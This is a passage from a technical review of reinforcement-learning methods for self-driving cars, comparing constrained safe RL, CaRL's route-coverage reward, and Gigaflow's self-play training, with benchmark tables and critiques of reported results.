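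By then the car has already driven into the gap. The short-term constraint discourages dangerous actions but, unlike a shield, does not block them. Hu and colleagues write that their method ensures safety during training, but both the policy and the validation network start out untrained, so neither can protect the first drives. The published training objective for the validation network penalises only positive outputs for safe sequences and negative outputs for unsafe ones, so a network that always outputs zero gets a perfect score while detecting nothing.

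The team trained the method for 10 million steps in MetaDrive, the simulator from the EGPO experiments, on 20 random maps with three-lane roads, other traffic and obstacles, and tested it on 20 new maps. Most of the baselines are variations on the same idea. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) gives the formulas for two of them. Feasible Actor-Critic learns a separate multiplier λ(s) for each state, so the penalty for danger can be higher at a roundabout than on an empty road. Safety Layer is a form of action projection that uses learned cost predictions.

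| Method | How it handles cost | Success rate | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 71% | 15.25 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | One multiplier | 63% | 2.56 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | One multiplier | 27% | 1.57 |
| TD3-Lagrangian | One multiplier | 74% | 9.23 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | A multiplier for each state | 68% | 3.29 |
| Exact Penalty Optimization | Fixed penalty weight | 73% | 4.29 |
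| Safety Layer | Corrects each action | 73% | 12.91 |
| Recovery RL | A second policy takes over in danger | 78% | 14.18 |
| Long- and short-term constraints | Two multipliers | 91% | 1.31 |

Of the methods compared, PPO-Lagrangian is the most similar to the new method with its short-term constraint removed. The new method had about half the cost of PPO-Lagrangian and a much higher success rate. The difference in cost between the new method and TRPO-Lagrangian, which had the higher cost, is small compared with the standard deviations of about 1, but TRPO-Lagrangian rarely reached the destination. The success rate counts only arrivals, so a drive can count as a success even if the car hit something. An average cost of 1.31 means more than one collision or lane departure per drive.

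In a separate test, the new method completed all 50 runs at each of three types of location (a motorway ramp, a sharp left turn and an intersection) and 94% of runs at a roundabout. Exact Penalty Optimization had lower costs at the roundabout and the intersection but completed fewer runs, because its car often left the lane to avoid other vehicles.

### The rules inside the short-term constraint

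The validation network learns to recognise infeasible states, which Hu and colleagues define by "predefined rules". Most of the expert knowledge about danger enters through these rules, but the paper does not spell them out.

The rules matter even more because five steps is a short time. In the EGPO experiments, five steps in MetaDrive lasted about one second. If the same is true here, the network's warning covers only the next second, while a car travelling at 80 km/h, the maximum speed in the reward, needs 3.7 seconds to stop at 6 m/s². The network can therefore flag danger in time only if the rules classify a state as infeasible well before the impact, which would mean that people have built braking distance into the rules, much as Zoon did in his shields. Hu and colleagues want to adapt the number of steps to the situation in future work.

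### Estimating risk from data

A learned risk estimate could replace such rules. In *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) base one on how far ahead drivers plan, which is further on an open road than in a tight spot. They first trained a driving agent in simulation by reinforcement learning and let it choose to plan between 0.5 and 4 seconds ahead. They then trained a second network to predict this planning time from the positions and speeds of surrounding traffic. A short planning time counts as high risk, so nobody has to label situations as dangerous.

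The risk estimate controls how strict a shield is while a new policy learns. The shield requires a gap in metres equal to the car's speed in km/h. If the gap is too short, the car has T = 4 − 0.035 × risk seconds to restore it, with the risk in per cent, and the shield overrides the policy if it brakes too gently to do so. Suppose the car is travelling at 36 km/h, 34 m behind a vehicle at the same speed, so the gap is 2 m too short. At a risk of 0%, the car has 4 seconds and must brake at 2 × 2/4² = 0.25 m/s² or more. At a risk of 57%, it has 2 seconds and must brake at 1 m/s² or more.

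The gap is still a hand-written rule, which Yang and colleagues base on expert experience and traffic law. The learned part adjusts only how quickly the car must comply.

On a simulated three-lane road with pedestrians crossing, the new policy had a collision rate of 0% during training. The rate was 67.8% for SAC without a safety mechanism and over 83% for two constrained methods, TRPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep each update within the cost limit. These figures are weak evidence against constrained learning because TRPO-Lagrangian seems not to have learned the task at all. Its collision rate after training was still 83%, twice that of SAC.

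They are also weak evidence that the risk estimate prevents collisions, because the same type of shield without it had a collision rate of only 0.12%. The benefit of the estimate was more efficient driving. In traffic without pedestrians, it raised the average speed during training from 11.6–11.8 m/s to 12.6 m/s and roughly halved the share of steps in which the shield intervened, to 2.7%. The 0% also excludes the first agent, which learned about danger from a penalty of 50 for each collision.

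Yang and colleagues then tested the policy in a real car on a closed 430 m road in Shanghai, while a simulator generated the other vehicles. The car changed lanes and overtook them smoothly, which shows that the policy can control a real vehicle but not that it can handle real drivers.

*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) uses a risk model instead of a distance rule. The model predicts how many steps remain until the next violation, looking up to 60 steps ahead, and the policy receives this prediction as an extra observation. If a car hits something at step 100, the state at step 90 gets the label 10. Every useful label therefore comes from a collision or a departure from the road during training.

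The team added this model to five constrained methods and trained them on recorded scenes from Waymo and nuPlan, with a cost of 2 for colliding or leaving the road. The table shows the results on new scenes for two of the methods.

| Method and scenes | Cost without → with risk model | Success without → with risk model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, Waymo | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, nuPlan | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
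| TRPO with a PID multiplier, Waymo | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% |
| TRPO with a PID multiplier, nuPlan | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |

The risk model often helped the car reach its destination, but it did not reliably make the driving safer. Replays of the human drives had costs of only 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on nuPlan.

### Warnings from images and text

A model trained on other data might recognise danger before the learner's first crash. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming used CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a description. They compared each frame with phrases such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" and reported that the danger score rose several steps before a collision. Their evidence included a plot of a single drive. Three months later, a systematic test in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* found instead that CLIP's danger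 scores on the racing track were lower on average before contact, so they gave no warning.

The September paper also tested a CLIP-based reward bonus in MetaDrive. The share of episodes that exceeded four times the permitted cost fell from 31.6% to 19.4% on the largest maps with the densest traffic, but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% on the smallest maps with the lightest traffic. Part of the improvement may again come from cars that hardly moved.

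Larger models may do better. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng et al., 2026) uses one to assess several consecutive camera frames whenever a simpler detector finds a safety-critical object. In CARLA, collision rates stayed low even without the explicit collision penalty in the reward. The finished policy drives without the large model, which would be too slow for real-time control. This approach reduces the need for crashes as a training signal, but it relies on human knowledge instead, namely the text and images that the model learned from and people's written descriptions of good and bad driving.

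### What a crash cost can replace

A crash cost can replace rules about how to avoid a collision, such as a minimum gap, but not rules whose violation usually causes no collision. A car that runs a red light at an empty junction incurs no crash cost, so developers have to add a separate cost if they want it to stop. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by writing rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and adding a cost for each violation. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) sets separate cost limits, each with its own multiplier, to enforce constraints on the vehicle's dynamics.

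The cost signal also weakens as the policy improves. If a policy crashes in 1% of episodes, a batch of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no crash. With d = 0.01 and η = 10, λ then falls by 0.1, although the policy is no safer. With a limit of one crash per million episodes, even a policy that crashed at ten times this rate would go 100,000 episodes between crashes on average, so λ would fall in nearly every batch. On a real road, a shield or guardian would also have to prevent the crashes that the method learns from, so constrained learning is most useful in a simulator.

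The method of Hu and colleagues uses expert knowledge at four of the seven entry points. The car receives checkpoints along its route and exact distances to obstacles. The simulator supplies the vehicle's physics. People wrote the reward for progress and smooth driving, the cost, its limit and the rules for infeasible states. They also designed the roads and traffic of the training world. The policy starts from random weights, without demonstrations, and nothing overrides its actions at run time. Yang and colleagues added a run-time check with a hand-written safe distance.

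## Taking hand-written driving rules out of the reward: CaRL

Constrained learning puts crashes into a separate cost, but people still write the reward for driving well. In CARLA research, that reward has often given the learner points for doing what a crude rule-based driver would have done. CaRL, a planner that Jaeger and colleagues trained in both CARLA and nuPlan, earns points for covering its route and loses them for infractions, with no rule-based driver in its reward.

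### A rule-based driver inside the reward

The Twizy learned from a very simple reward, but on an empty road. Earlier researchers found that in traffic, simple rewards gave the learner too little feedback, so they added rewards to guide it at every step. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists many of these, including small bonuses for each step without a collision and rewards for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

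One widely used design comes from Roach, a CARLA planner described by Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*. Roach started from random weights and learned with PPO over 10 million steps. Its reward at each step is a sum of five terms:

r = r_speed + r_position + r_rotation + r_action + r_terminal.

The speed term is 1 − |s − s_desired|/6, where s is the car's speed and s_desired is its target speed, both in m/s. The position term subtracts 0.5 per metre between the car and the centre line of its planned route, and the rotation term subtracts 1 per radian between the car's heading and the lane's. The action term subtracts 0.1 when the steering changes noticeably from one step to the next. The terminal term is −1 − s if the car hits something or runs a red light or stop sign.

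The desired speed comes from the hazard detector of CARLA's Autopilot, a rule-based driver. It is 6 m/s (22 km/h) on a clear road and falls linearly to zero as the car approaches a hazard. Suppose the desired speed is 3 m/s, but the car is travelling at 5 m/s, half a metre off-centre. The speed term is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67 and the position term is −0.25, so the reward is 0.42. A car travelling at 3 m/s in the middle of the lane gets a reward of 1.

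The learner therefore finds out at every step how close it came to what the rules prescribe, and this feedback is almost a demonstration in numerical form. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calls an earlier reward of this type "somewhat supervisory".

### What the rules cost

A policy trained this way learns the detector's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report that Roach slows down on motorways for vehicles in neighbouring lanes, because the detector counted them as obstacles during training. Roach also tends to collide after right turns, because the detector covers only a sector of about 40 degrees and misses vehicles and pedestrians on the right.

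The planned route causes similar trouble. A search algorithm picks the lane in advance, and the episode ends if the car strays more than 3.5 m from it. Roach therefore has to change lanes where the algorithm planned, even if another vehicle is in the way. It should then stop and wait, which is dangerous on a motorway, but Jaeger and colleagues found that it often crashed instead.

CaRL argues that hand-written driving rules in the reward put an upper bound on performance, because the reward treats the rules' decisions as optimal. This is certainly true of speed in Roach, whose reward never favours driving faster than 6 m/s. In other respects the bound is looser. On an older CARLA test, Roach had a driving score of 95, compared with 87 for the Autopilot whose detector had helped to train it, and Roach ran far fewer red lights. The reward's terminal term penalises actual collisions and red-light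 violations, so the policy can learn to handle some situations that the detector gets wrong.

The other harm is that the learner can collect points without driving. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car receives the full speed reward at every step. Red phases in CARLA are long and green ones short, and some policies learned to stay stopped through the green until the next red.

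A made-up example shows why this is attractive to a beginner. Suppose the light is green for 10 seconds and red for 30, the car makes ten decisions a second, and γ is 0.99. At the start of a green phase, a car that stays where it is can expect a discounted reward of about 35, while a perfect driver can expect 100. A beginner that sets off at 6 m/s and crashes after three seconds gets only about 21. Waiting earns more reward until the beginner can drive for around five seconds without crashing.

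Jaeger and colleagues observed this behaviour after roughly 2 million steps. In many training runs it eventually faded, but traces remained. One fully trained policy slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 m/s after passing it, presumably because slowing down made the light more likely to turn red before it arrived.

### Points for covering the route

CaRL's reward at step t is

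r_t = RC_t · ∏p_t − T.

RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car covers during the step. ∏p_t is the product of several soft penalty factors, each between 0 and 1, for things a driver should normally avoid but may have to do to prevent a crash.

| Soft infraction | Factor |
|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in oncoming lanes | 0 |
| Leaving the lane centre, outside junctions | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
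| Speeding | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Being on course for a collision within one second | 0.5 |
| Harsh driving | 1 − 0.5 × (share of six comfort limits exceeded) |

In CARLA, the last two factors stay in force for 500 simulator steps, or 50 seconds, so a single close call is expensive.

Serious infractions end the episode. These are collisions, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 m from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. T is 1 for a collision or running a red light, and 0 otherwise.

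Take a route of 1 km and a car that makes ten decisions a second. It is travelling at 54 km/h (15 m/s) where the limit is 50, and is otherwise driving correctly. In one step it covers 1.5 m, or 0.15% of the route. It is 4 km/h too fast, so the speeding factor is 0.5 and the reward is

0.15 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.075.

At exactly 50 km/h, the car would cover slightly less ground but earn 0.139, so speeding loses points even though it gets the car to the end sooner.

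Now suppose the same car, at 10 m/s, runs into a parked van. It was already on course for a collision, so a factor of 0.5 applies. It covers 1 m in its last step, and the reward is

0.1 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.95.

Most of the loss from a crash is reward the car can no longer collect. If 400 m of the route remained, the car loses up to 40 points, discounted to about 10 at the moment of the crash if it was driving at 10 m/s and γ = 0.99.

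T has to be small so that an agent early in training can earn more by driving than by staying parked. If it covers 30 m without soft infractions and then crashes, it earns 3 − 1 = 2 points, compared with zero for staying parked. With Roach's penalty of 7 for a crash at 6 m/s, the same drive would earn 3 − 7 = −4 points, which is worse than staying parked.

A full route is worth only 100 points, and a stationary car earns none, so the green-light trick no longer works. The reward also leaves the choice of speed and lane to the policy. But the soft penalties are still hand-written driving rules. When Jaeger and colleagues left out the lane-centre factor, the policy learned to drive but ignored the lanes.

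### Why the mini-batch size matters

PPO divides each batch of driving data into mini-batches and makes one update per mini-batch. The standard size in earlier CARLA work was 256 samples. The table shows average driving scores on longest6 v2, with standard deviations over five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL's | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

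The rule-based hints helped considerably with small mini-batches, but with large ones, the policy trained on Roach's reward did not drive on many routes. By the end of training, it had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer.

Jaeger and colleagues suspect a local optimum, a policy that every small change makes worse even though a much better policy exists. On a clear road, Roach's reward for a stationary car in the middle of its lane is 0. Suppose the learner tries moving at 3 m/s and ends up 0.8 m off-centre and 0.15 radians (9 degrees) askew, with a twitchy steering wheel. Its reward is

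0.5 − 0.4 − 0.15 − 0.1 = −0.15.

Moving is worse than standing still until the learner can also steer. With CaRL's reward, however, the same clumsy step on a 1 km route earns a small but positive reward of 0.03 × 0.54 = 0.016 if the lane is 3.5 m wide.

A small mini-batch gives a noisy estimate of the best update direction, and the noise may occasionally push the policy out of a local optimum. A larger mini-batch averages out much of the noise, so the policy is more likely to stay stuck.

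This fits the results, but the paper offers it as a hypothesis and does not test it separately. The number of updates may also have affected the results. If both settings used the same 10 million samples, the larger mini-batches allowed only about 39,000 updates instead of 156,000. With more training, the policy that had just begun to accelerate might also have learned to steer. Still, CaRL's reward produced better driving under the same conditions, so it is at least less sensitive to them.

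The table is weaker evidence that the simple reward by itself leads to better driving. The best score with the simple reward is only 4 points above the best with Roach's reward, and that difference is within the spread between runs. The practical benefit is that large mini-batches let developers run many simulators in parallel and train on far more data.

### From 10 million to 300 million samples

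The final CARLA model trained on 300 million samples from 128 parallel simulators, with a mini-batch of 16,384. Training took a week on one server with eight graphics processors. At ten steps a second, the samples amount to about 8,300 hours, or nearly a year, of continuous driving. The driving score rose from 31 with 10 million samples to 64 with 300 million, and route completion from 63% to 82%.

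The starting score of 31 is lower than the 38 in the previous table because the researchers had changed the policy's input. Roach's view extended only 30 m ahead, but a car braking at 6 m/s² needs 41 m to stop from 80 km/h, so it could not have stopped in time for an obstacle that had just come into view. CaRL's view extends 78 m ahead. The researchers also removed the planned lane from the input outside junctions so that the policy would choose lanes by itself. These changes reduced collisions with vehicles by about a third, but the car took more wrong turns and its score fell by 10 points. Training on more data recovered much of the lost route completion.

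The rise from 31 to 64 therefore combines the effects of more samples and larger mini-batches. The two rewards were never compared at this scale, so Roach's reward might also have improved with 300 million samples, although its collapse at a mini-batch size of 1,024 makes this doubtful.

The next table compares the final model with other planners on longest6 v2. PlanT is an imitation learner that Jaeger and colleagues trained to copy PDM-Lite.

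| Planner | Type | Driving score | Route completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Rules | 73 | 100% |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% |
| PlanT | Imitation | 62 | 96% |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 39% |

CaRL hit other vehicles about one-seventh as often as Roach did, but twice as often as PDM-Lite. Part of PDM-Lite's lead comes from its advance notice of emergencies, which a real car would not have. PDM-Lite also drives more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h to CaRL's 16.4 km/h, which may help it avoid collisions.

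Most of CaRL's infractions are missed motorway exits and collisions in which a car running a red light hits it from behind. CARLA counts rear-end collisions as the fault of the tested car, so some of these infractions may reflect how the test assigns fault more than how well the policy drives. In one example, though, CaRL tried to get out of the way but accelerated too slowly.

### The doubtful score of Think2Drive

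Think2Drive learns inside a world model, a neural network that imitates the simulator and runs much faster. *Is Sora a World Simulator?* (2024), a survey, reports that it reached expert-level driving on the newer version of CARLA after three days of training on a single graphics processor. This claim is hard to reconcile with a driving score of 7.

The low score may be partly due to Jaeger and colleagues' reimplementation of Think2Drive. Think2Drive's code is not public, and its paper omits several important settings, which they had to infer. Their version also trained on fewer than 2 million CARLA steps. It used a different algorithm from CaRL and a rule-based target speed, so the gap between the two scores is weak evidence about the effect of the reward alone.

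But the original claim has problems too. The Think2Drive paper reports a driving score of 56.8 on "official" test routes and an average success rate of 84% for each staged emergency. The long routes that CARLA provides for development and validation contain about 90 emergencies in a row. If each failure multiplies the score by 0.65, a typical penalty, and nothing else goes wrong, the expected score is

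100 × (0.84 + 0.16 × 0.65)⁹⁰ ≈ 0.6.

Jaeger and colleagues arrive at the same figure by simulation and conclude that the reported score probably comes from other or modified routes.

### Two sets of nuPlan scores

nuPlan scenes last 15 seconds, even if the car completes its route earlier. A car that has finished has nothing left to earn and therefore nothing to lose by crashing, and policies trained with the plain reward drove aggressively. The nuPlan version of CaRL therefore adds a survival bonus:

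r*_t = 0.4 r_t + 60/N,

where N = 150 is the number of steps in a scene. Each step without a terminal infraction adds 0.4 points, so 60 of the 100 available points come from lasting until the end.

The team also removed the penalties for red lights and stop signs. nuPlan does not score these infractions, and the recorded drivers often appear to commit them because of labelling errors and human habits. A high nuPlan score is therefore no evidence that CaRL stops at red lights.

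The table gives scores on Val14, a selection of 1,118 scenes. Violations in the safety-critical parts of the score can reduce a scene's result to zero, while progress and comfort count toward it through a weighted average (*Mosaic*, 2026).

| Planner | Type | Non-reactive traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| CaRL, tuned for nuPlan | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 93.1 |
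| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| Replay of the human drive | Recording | 93.5 | 80.3 |

The human replay does badly in reactive traffic because it cannot respond when the other vehicles behave differently from the recording. PDM-Closed may have an advantage there, since it extends the same IDM formula that controls those vehicles. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the IDM traffic with traffic learned from data, learned planners performed clearly better.

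The two rows for CaRL are different models, so readers may come across different scores for what looks like the same method. Jaeger and colleagues report 91.3 and 90.6 in the published conference version, and still give those scores in the abstract of their August 2025 revision. The higher pair, 93.9 and 93.1, comes from a second model in the appendix, which was trained on a billion samples instead of 500 million, with a reward that copies nuPlan's own formula. The higher scores are therefore not a correction of the original result, and a paper that quotes them is probably citing this second model.

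The second reward is a weighted sum of progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, with weights in the ratio 5:5:4:2. This brings back the kind of trade-off that CaRL was meant to remove, including the local optimum of not driving. The learner can escape that optimum in nuPlan because each scene starts at the human driver's speed and replayed traffic may hit a car that stops from behind. In CARLA the same reward made driving worse, and Jaeger and colleagues do not recommend it for general use.

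The extra points also did not come from fewer collisions. In non-reactive traffic, the collision score went from 97.4 to 97.2 out of 100, while the comfort score rose from 89.1 to 97.1. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) reports a related problem with another planner, Plan-R1. Reinforcement learning raised its nuPlan score but also produced higher peaks of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

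### The expert knowledge CaRL still needs

In CARLA, CaRL uses expert knowledge at four of the seven entry points. Its perception is privileged because the policy receives a top-down picture drawn from exact simulator data. The picture shows the road, lanes, vehicles and their speeds, pedestrians, traffic lights and stop signs. A route planner marks the way through each junction. Jaeger and colleagues have not tested the policy with real sensors or in a real car.

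The policy controls the steering, throttle and brake directly, but the simulator supplies the vehicle's physics. People chose the infractions in the reward and the weight of each, and some of their choices are little more than guesses. For example, CARLA has no human reference values for comfort, so the team set the braking limit at 20 m/s², about twice what an ordinary car can reach on a dry road.

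People also shaped the training environment. A script generates random 1 km routes in eight towns and tries to place an emergency about every 100 m, with settings drawn from CARLA's hand-made examples. The final test uses six of the same towns and the same seven types of emergency, so it does not show how CaRL would handle a new town or a new type of emergency.

The policy starts from random weights and uses no demonstrations or run-time checks in CARLA. It also omits the part of Roach's training that encouraged the policy to brake in the last 100 steps before a collision. The nuPlan version relies more on human driving, since its scenes, starting speeds and limits for comfortable acceleration come from recordings.

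## Driving learned without human data: Gigaflow

Gigaflow, a simulator and training system from Apple, uses self-play, in which one policy controls every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian in the training traffic and learns from all of them at once. CaRL, by contrast, learned to drive among vehicles that followed CARLA's scripts or nuPlan's recordings. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025) trained the Gigaflow policy from random weights on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, without recordings of human drivers. They then tested it on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without further training.

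### How a training episode works

Training uses eight CARLA maps with 136 km of road in total. The team rescaled, sheared and mirrored them to make 128 variants. Mirroring also turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, which occurs in nuPlan's scenes from Singapore.

At the start of an episode, the simulator places between 1 and 150 agents at random positions on the road, facing random directions. Each agent gets a random destination and up to three waypoints. Nobody scripts any emergencies. Traffic jams, merges and conflicts at junctions arise because many agents are trying to reach different places on the same roads.

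Every 0.3 seconds, each agent observes its own speed and position in its lane, the nearby lanes and road edges, traffic lights, and the positions, speeds and sizes of the 20 nearest road users within 200 m. It doesn't observe where the others are going or how they are accelerating. Each point on a lane comes with its driving distance to the next goal, so the agent has roughly the information a satnav provides.

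The agent then chooses one of 12 actions, each of which combines a forward and a sideways jerk. The strongest braking action has a jerk of −15 m/s³. If a car is moving at constant speed, one 0.3 s step of this action brings its acceleration to −15 m/s³ × 0.3 s = −4.5 m/s², close to the limit of −5 m/s². The simulator moves every agent with a bicycle model, checks for collisions and calculates the rewards.

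Because one network controls every type of agent, from pedestrians to lorries, it also receives each agent's length, width and acceleration limits. The system has six million trainable parameters, split equally between the policy and the critic, which is needed only during training.

PPO updates both networks from the combined experience of all agents. The discount factor is 0.999, so a reward one minute away counts 82% as much as an immediate one. With so little discounting, the policy can learn to react early. In one test with an obstacle 156 m ahead on its usual route, the car took a different road.

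### Discarding uneventful driving

PPO changes the policy according to the advantage of each action, which measures how much better the result was than the critic predicted. After some training, most driving becomes uneventful. A car on an empty street receives almost exactly the reward the critic predicts, so the advantages of its actions are close to zero and barely change the policy.

Gigaflow discards such samples before each update, a technique that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call advantage filtering. The threshold is 1% of a moving average of the largest absolute advantage in each batch. If that average is 4, for example, the filter drops every sample with an advantage between −0.04 and 0.04. It would drop a sample with an advantage of 0.002 from a car cruising along, but keep one with an advantage of −0.5 from a car that has just cut off a cyclist.

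Filtering discards up to 80% of samples according to the main text, but about 80% on average and over 90% early in training according to the appendix. The simulator still has to produce these samples, but simulating a step takes little computation compared with updating the network. Filtering raised the training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps per second. In shorter runs with about a third of the final computing budget, it also led to a better policy. Without it, cars failed to reach up to 5% of their goals in time.

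Filtering also eases the problem Liu and Feng describe, in which rare dangerous events get lost among uninformative samples. But it can only select from samples already in the batch, so it doesn't help with events the simulator never produces.

### Reward terms and traffic law

The reward at each step is a sum of ten terms. Most have a weight that the simulator draws at random for each agent.

| Term | Effect | Weight | Encodes traffic law? |
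|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Adds 1 for each waypoint and for the destination | Fixed | No |
| Collision | Subtracts the weight, plus 0.1 for each m/s of speed | 0 to 3 | No |
| Leaving the road | Subtracts the weight | 0 to 3 | No |
| Comfort | Subtracts the weight for each limit exceeded on acceleration or jerk | 0 to 0.1 | No |
| Lane direction | Penalises driving against the lane's direction | 0.00025 to 0.025 | Yes |
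| Lane position | Favours a line at or near the lane centre | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | Partly |
| Forward movement | Adds a little for moving along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s | Fixed | No |
| Reversing | Subtracts a little while the car reverses | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | No |
| Red light | Subtracts the weight for crossing a stop line at red | 0 to 1 | Yes |
| Time | Subtracts a tiny amount while the car is moving | Fixed | No |

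Only the terms for red lights and lane direction clearly encode traffic law. The main text also mentions a penalty for ignoring stop signs, but the detailed definition covers only red lights. No term deals with right of way or following distance. There is no penalty for speeding either, because the simulator caps each vehicle's speed at 30 m/s (108 km/h) or less.

The red-light term required a change to the training world. Because later rewards are discounted, a long wait can reduce a driver's return by more than the penalty for running the light. For a driver with three waypoints and a destination ahead, worth 4 points in total, a 10-second red light delays these rewards by 33 steps and lowers their present value by at most 4 × (1 − 0.999³³) = 0.13 points. Leaving aside the smaller terms and the risk of a crash, any driver with a red-light weight above 0.13 does better by waiting. A 90-second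 light could lower the value by 1.04 points, which is more than the largest possible penalty, so even a driver with the highest red-light weight might learn to run it. The team therefore limited red lights to 10 seconds in training. They found that the policy still waited at much longer lights in the benchmarks.

### Cautious and reckless drivers from one network

Each agent keeps its weights for a whole episode, and the network receives them as an input. This reward conditioning produces very different drivers.

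For example, suppose a driver can gain 0.05 points by squeezing into a gap, at some risk of a collision at 10 m/s. With a collision weight of 0, a crash loses the driver 1 point, so the gap is worth taking if the risk is below 5%. With a weight of 3, a crash loses the driver 4 points, so the risk must be below 1.25%. Both percentages leave out any points the driver would have gained after the crash. Other combinations of weights produce drivers who run red lights, and a few who drive against the traffic.

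An agent can't observe other agents' weights, so it can't tell whether the car in the next lane is cautious or reckless. If all drivers were cautious, a policy could push into small gaps and count on the others to brake. In mixed traffic, this leads to collisions with reckless drivers, so the policy learns to leave a margin for other drivers' mistakes.

Gigaflow adds even worse drivers to its simulation. Up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. The policy doesn't train on these agents' experience, but it has to learn to share the road with them.

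After training, developers can choose the weights. Setting the collision weight to 3 makes the network drive cautiously without retraining, even though it also learned to drive recklessly.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports that this method reduces overfitting to the training traffic, a common weakness of self-play planners. However, all the drivers are still versions of one policy, and they vary only within the ranges that people chose for the weights.

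### The cost of 1.6 billion kilometres

Gigaflow can run 38,400 worlds at once on a single computer with eight graphics processors because the worlds are very simple. Vehicles are rectangles on an almost flat map, and the simulator produces no images. It detects collisions but doesn't calculate what happens to the cars afterwards.

A full Gigaflow training run takes just under ten days on eight graphics processors and covers a trillion agent steps, or about 9,500 years of driving. CaRL's final CARLA model trained for a week on the same number of processors and collected nearly one year of driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues estimate that Gigaflow's training cost under $5 per million km at public cloud prices, so the whole run cost less than about $8,000.

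This figure does not include development. The team trained many policies to a high standard, watched videos of their crashes and identified the ones caused by errors in the simulator. For instance, some cars appeared to leave the road because the map files contained gaps of less than a millimetre between neighbouring lanes. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports that a later attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's results with other software did not reach the same performance.

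### Crashes during training

The policy learned about collisions by colliding during training. The team tested it at several stages on a motorway where a blockage forces multiple lanes to merge into one. The training times in the table assume 1.2 million steps per second.

| Agent steps | Training time | Behaviour at the blockage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.4 minutes | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
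| 1 billion | 14 minutes | Cars avoid collisions but cannot merge across several lanes |
| 5 billion | 1.2 hours | Some merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually fail |
| 10 billion | 2.3 hours | Cars in the leftmost lane sometimes succeed |
| 100 billion | 23 hours | All cars get through without an incident |

The first row represents nearly a year of combined driving, after which the cars still could not stay in their lanes. No safety driver could supervise such a learner on a road. Gigaflow avoids the problem of training-time safety rather than solving it, because the crashes happen in simulation, where they harm nobody. Throughout training, its population also includes drivers with collision weights near zero, so dangerous driving is a permanent part of the method.

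The traffic in Gigaflow improves along with the policy. Early in training, the policy drives among other beginners, but later it has to merge among drivers who are as good at taking gaps as it is. *TerraZero* (2026), which describes another self-play simulator, calls this an automatic curriculum, because better opponents create harder situations without anyone designing them.

### Results on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax

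The tests were zero-shot, meaning the policy had not trained on any of the benchmarks. The table compares the policy with the best earlier planner the team included. The CARLA figures are driving scores.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier planner |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, leaderboard 1 test routes | 93 | 90 (rule-based expert) |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 (rule-based expert) |
| CARLA, longest6 | 92 | 83 (rule-based expert) |
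| nuPlan, Val14 with reactive traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 (Diffusion-ES) |
| Waymax | 99.2 | At most 94.3 (behaviour cloning) |

The policy's CARLA results are strong, but it had trained on distorted versions of CARLA maps, so the roads were not entirely new. On longest6, the policy hit other vehicles less than half as often as the rule-based expert, although it sometimes left the road, which the expert never did. Its score of 92 is not comparable with CaRL's 64, because CaRL was tested on the harder longest6 v2.

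nuPlan is a better test of generalisation because its maps come from real cities. CaRL scored 90.6 there with its standard model and 93.1 with the tuned one, and both had trained on nuPlan's own scenes. Gigaflow's lead over Diffusion-ES comes mostly from progress and comfort. On avoiding at-fault collisions, the two planners scored 98.4 and 97.7.

On Waymax, the policy collided in 0.43% of scenes and left the road in another 0.43%. Behaviour cloning collided in 4.59% of scenes, and a replay of the human drive in 0.61%. The lead over behaviour cloning is large, but the baselines come from the 2023 paper that introduced the simulator. The team also devised the overall score, which multiplies progress by the share of scenes without a collision or a departure from the road.

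### Who was to blame for the collisions

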